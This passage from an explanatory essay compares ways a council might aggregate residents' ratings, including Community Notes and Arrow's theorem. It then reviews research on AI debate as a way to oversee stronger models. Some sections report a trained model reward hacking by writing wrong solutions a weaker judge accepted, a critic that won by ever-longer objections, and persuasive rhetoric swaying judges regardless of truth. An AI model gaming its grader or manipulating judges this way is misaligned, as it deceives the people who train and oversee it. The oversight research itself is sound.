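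Coverage is much worse. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached a consensus, for or against, on only 11.5 per cent of notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never received a helpful one. Some of those posts didn't need a correction, so the figure overstates the failures. But coverage may be shrinking. Storyboard18's *Study finds most of X’s Community Notes never see the light* (2025) reports that the share of English-language notes published fell from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9 per cent in early 2025.

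Many notes also arrive late. Only 13.5 per cent of the eventual helpful notes had appeared by the time half of a post's activity was over. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) cites a study of 237,180 cascades of posts and reposts, which found that notes reduced a post's spread once they appeared but often came too late for its most viral stage. The council can wait weeks for residents to rate its memo, so delay would matter less for it than low coverage.

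### What each rule values

Suppose residents fall into two camps, with 70 per cent in one and 30 per cent in the other, and rate two memos from 0 to 10. The large camp gives memo A 9 and the small camp gives it 3. Both camps give memo B 6.5. All these figures are invented, and the council knows them exactly, so there is no error left for the panel to cancel. The choice between the memos still depends on the rule:

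| Rule | Memo A | Memo B | Winner | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over residents | 7.2 | 6.5 | A | One person's gain can make up for another's loss |
| Majority vote | 70% | 30% | A | Strength of feeling doesn't count |
| Average of the two camps | 6 | 6.5 | B | Camps count equally, whatever their size |
| Score from the least satisfied camp | 3 | 6.5 | B | The unhappiest camp decides |
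| Share of residents giving at least 6 | 70% | 100% | B | Anything above 6 is no better than 6 |

Each assumption in the last column is a judgement about what residents owe one another, so no measurement of the memos could show which is correct. A councillor who says that the panel chose memo A leaves out that the choice also depended on the rule for combining the ratings. Under another rule, the same ratings would have put memo B first.

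The result also depends on how the council defines a camp. Suppose the small camp's 6.5 for memo B is an average of 2 from low earners, who make up a third of the camp, and 8.75 from the rest. Everyone in the small camp gives memo A 3. If the council treats low earners as a separate camp, the lowest camp score is 3 for memo A and 2 for memo B, so the rule now favours A instead of B.

Rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. If the small camp exaggerates by rating memo A 0 and memo B 10, the averages become 6.3 and 7.55, and B wins. A majority vote between two memos gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, but only because it ignores how strongly people feel.

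A cleverer rule can't remove the need to choose. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any combination of rankings, follow the group's preference whenever it is unanimous, rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and not let one person decide everything. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If three equal groups of residents rank three memos A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two-thirds of residents prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

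Averaging scores avoids Arrow's result because scores contain more information than rankings. But averaging them assumes that a driver's 9 and a bus passenger's 9 represent the same amount of satisfaction, which the council cannot check.

### Bland answers and correct minorities

Critics object that cross-camp agreement rewards answers with little content. Suppose a third memo recommends more consultation, and both camps give it 7. It would beat memo B under every rule in the table that compares camps, although the council would learn nothing from it. The council can prevent the worst cases by accepting only memos that make a definite recommendation and give a probability for each predicted effect. A bias would remain towards mild measures, such as a charge too small to annoy drivers or reduce traffic. That bias is a fault if the council wants the largest fall in traffic, but it could be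 an advantage if the council would lose the next election over a higher charge and its successor would repeal it.

The more serious objection is that a correct claim can fail because one camp doesn't want to believe it. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, an automated news feed added the votes for one group of candidates a minute before it added those for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. Posts on X claimed that he had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update, but he received 21,870 votes across the two updates. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that people and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes correcting the claim, and that none won approval from both sides. It argues that disagreement along party lines could now block a basic fact-check.

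This was probably not an isolated failure. In October 2026 the watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts on X that repeated false claims about the US midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), only 13 carried a note. NewsGuard chose a subject on which the two sides are deeply divided, so the figure doesn't show how the system performs on other subjects.

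A majority vote can also reject a correct minority view. If only one engineer notices that the memo's 31,000 vehicles should be 13,000 and everyone else trusts the memo, her correction will fail under both majority vote and cross-camp approval. Cross-camp approval also lets a minority block a correct claim that most people accept, but it stops a large camp from passing off its own opinions as facts.

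The council can avoid much of this trouble by checking facts against records instead of putting them to a vote. Residents' approval is better evidence of whether they can accept the cost to low earners. If they disagree about that cost, the council should publish each camp's rating beside the combined score, so that readers who see memo A's 7.2 also see that one camp gave it a 3.

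## Debate between opposing advocates

If only one engineer notices that the memo's figure of 31,000 vehicles should be 13,000, she will lose a vote, but she might persuade the councillors if the council lets her challenge the memo's author in front of them. The councillors then only have to check the traffic counter log she points to, rather than find the error themselves.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and each can point out errors in the other's case. A less informed judge, a person or a weaker model, then decides which answer is correct. A developer can use the verdict as a grade or, during training, to reward the winner.

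The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the memo reaches its estimate of the charge's benefits in twelve steps, one of which is wrong. The memo's advocate has to defend all twelve, but her opponent only needs to expose the wrong one, and the judge only needs to check that one. The opponent's advantage disappears if the judge can't check the disputed step. A councillor can look up a vehicle count, but he may not be able to tell a sound objection to a statistical model from an unsound one.

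### Disputes of fact

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often judges get it right. They usually compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy unaided and their accuracy after hearing a single adviser argue for one answer. In many studies, researchers assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time.

In 2024, Khan and others tested debates about texts that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that debate beat a single adviser here, but that its advantage weakened when the judge could read the text too. Some of the early success therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with human advisers, in which many of the judges' errors arose because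 the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to reveal.

Two later studies tested people who began with mistaken or strongly held beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In each session, a participant judged a claim, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with an adviser.

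Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each kind of help:

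| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: everyone | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptics | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

Judges with a single adviser also had time to reconsider but didn't improve overall, so extra thinking time doesn't explain the gains from debate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise debate's final lead over the single adviser, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics (not statistically significant). But debate helped both groups equally, by about 7 points. Its lead was larger among mainstream judges because the single adviser made their judgements worse.

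The judges remained overconfident. When Rahman and colleagues treated the judges' stated confidence as a probability, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a session with the adviser. Someone who always said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

Guessing could account for about half of the 16.3-point gain in Carro and colleagues' study. Each question had two possible answers, so judges who ignored their earlier beliefs and guessed at random would have risen from 41.3 to 50 per cent correct. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and in a group that small, 57.6 per cent correct could still be luck. Another group read debates and then discussed them with others. Across both groups, 61.3 per cent of judges ended up with the correct answer, which is harder to attribute to guessing. Confidence was some guide to who was right. Three-quarters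 of the judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate had the correct answer, but only 28 per cent of judges were that confident.

### How good a single adviser has to be

An adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time is a weak competitor. Elasky and colleagues make this objection, and Rahman and colleagues' results show how much depends on it. Combining their figures, judges ended up right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, and in about 37 per cent when it argued for the false answer. If a fraction x of the advice is correct, judges will be right with probability

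0.84x + 0.37(1 − x)

When x is about 0.7, this matches the 70 per cent that judges achieved after debate. An adviser that chose its own answer and was right more than 70 per cent of the time would therefore have helped these judges more than a debate did, provided they responded to it in the same way.

The council doesn't know how often its adviser is right about congestion charges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with a single adviser as the adviser became stronger, and became less accurate as a result. A debate is worse than relying on a single adviser who is usually right, but it limits the damage when the adviser is wrong.

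### Debates judged by models

Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison. A model proposed its own solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge model then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions.

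| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues haven't tested whether the pattern holds for tasks that a program can't check. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal didn't measurably help.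 If that also holds for policy advice, the council could get much of a debate's value by asking a second system to criticise the memo once.

The model judges in Carro and colleagues' study had less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a true or a false general belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate when it held the true belief (91.4 to 93.4 per cent) and less accurate when it held the false one (13.1 to 8.1), so hearing both sides slightly strengthened whichever belief it had been given. The study's human judges were better at abandoning a false belief. The models tested are older ones, and current models may behave differently.

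Debate may also help when developers use a judge to train a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with grades from a weaker Gemini judge. Without a critic, the grades kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge stayed accurate for much longer when the researchers added a critic that received a higher reward if the judge rejected the solution. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when training used an answer key.

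Delaying the decline matters more than the 2 extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. But the benefit depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The limit prevented this but also leaves less room to explain a complicated error.

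### Whether verdicts follow the truth or the advocate

Debate works only if being right helps an advocate more than being eloquent does. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. Manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side using it (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. If the truthful side would win 60 per cent of evenly matched debates (an invented figure), a shift of that size towards its opponent would reduce its chances to about 51 per cent. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one model judge. In training, both sides would have a reason to learn these techniques, and the effects might partly cancel.

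In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the choice of advocate affects the decision. They took 15 cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed and had four models write arguments for each side. Twenty versions of judge models then decided the cases, with the advocates assigned to sides at random. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, each advocate would have won half the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and more than 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

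This doesn't prove that any verdict was wrong, because these cases have no agreed right answer. A stronger advocate may win by finding a better legal point, which a debate should reward. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence of this. GPT-4o with a summary of the arguments from the real case beat GPT-4o without one 56 to 68 per cent of the time. But the judges also responded to something that people with legal training didn't value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive of the four, whereas neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates barely agreed with each other either (kappa 0.12).

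A judge that is hard to persuade isn't necessarily a good one. GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, was the least affected by the choice of advocate, but it changed 58 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides. It seems to have resisted the stronger advocate mainly because it couldn't distinguish stronger arguments from weaker ones. The most stable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11 per cent of its verdicts. That may be just ordinary inconsistency, since even without arguments it gave its usual answer to a case only about nine times in ten.

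The gap between advocates in this experiment exists partly because the researchers deliberately chose models of different ability. Irving and colleagues proposed debate between equally capable advocates, so neither side should have a general advantage in skill. The council would lose this protection if it let an AI system defend the memo against a residents' group, since such systems can out-persuade even champion debaters.

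A single adviser's explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's explanation. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the drop could be chance, but the explanations clearly didn't help much. Judge models that gave a verdict without reasoning beforehand improved from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent when they saw the explanation. Explanations therefore seem most useful to raters who haven't worked through the problem, as most councillors wouldn't have.

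Those raters also depend most on the explanation being honest. Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to give explanations that were less useful for spotting errors. They also followed one small model through its training, using wrong answers that judge models had accepted without an explanation. When shown the model's explanations, the judges caught 72 per cent of these errors before preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers, and 60 per cent afterwards. Rewording the explanations didn't help raters find mistakes, but adding outside information did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem. An opponent in a debate could supply that kind of information, though this study didn't test debates.

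### Disputes of value

All the accuracy figures above come from questions with known answers. The question of whether low earners should bear part of the cost of the charge has no known answer, so nobody can measure how often judges of that debate are right.

A debate can still make the choice clearer. The advocate for the charge might get her opponent to admit that the parking levy would also cost low earners money, because some employers would pass it on. He might get her to admit that most people entitled to the discount won't apply for it. The council can check both of these factual claims. The councillors would then know more about how each option would affect different people, and any remaining disagreement would be about how much those effects matter. The council could test whether the debate had helped by asking each councillor to state the best argument against the option he prefers.

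The final vote is harder to interpret because it mixes support for a position with the skill of its advocate. One way to separate the two is to repeat the debate with the advocates swapping sides and a new group of residents judging. Suppose 70 per cent of judges favour the discount when advocate X argues for it, but only 40 per cent do when advocate Y argues for it. Average support is 55 per cent, and support is 30 points higher when X argues for the discount than when Y does. The council should then be wary of the 70 per cent figure, and even the 55 per cent average reflects only what these judges prefer after hearing both advocates.

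### Evidence with a shared flaw

Debate also has a weakness on factual questions that depend on a large body of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, argue that it lacks a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. In Irving's original design, a debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, so the judge can settle the claim by checking one disputed link. That suits a proof, but the case for a congestion charge is more likely to rest on many uncertain studies.

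Suppose ten studies of other cities all find that a charge reduces traffic. Each study would have an 80 per cent chance of that finding if charges really work and a 40 per cent chance if they don't, and the council starts out thinking the two equally likely (all figures invented). If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds, and together they make it 1,024 to 1 that charges work. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten used a method that finds a reduction whatever happens. The odds become

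(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 2

so the probability that charges work is about 66 per cent instead of 99.9. An opponent who challenged the studies one at a time might find nothing wrong with how any of them applied the method, and the judge would have no reason to reject any of them.

A good opponent would help by pointing out the shared method, but the judge would still have to decide how likely the method is to be faulty. If the chance is 1 per cent instead of 10, the probability that charges work is 92 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect human experts to disagree about such judgements, whereas current forms of debate assume that one person can make them correctly. They still think breaking a question into parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams used in safety engineering to record which pieces of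 evidence depend on which. The council could use one to see that all ten studies depend on the same method, but someone would still have to estimate the chance that the method is faulty.
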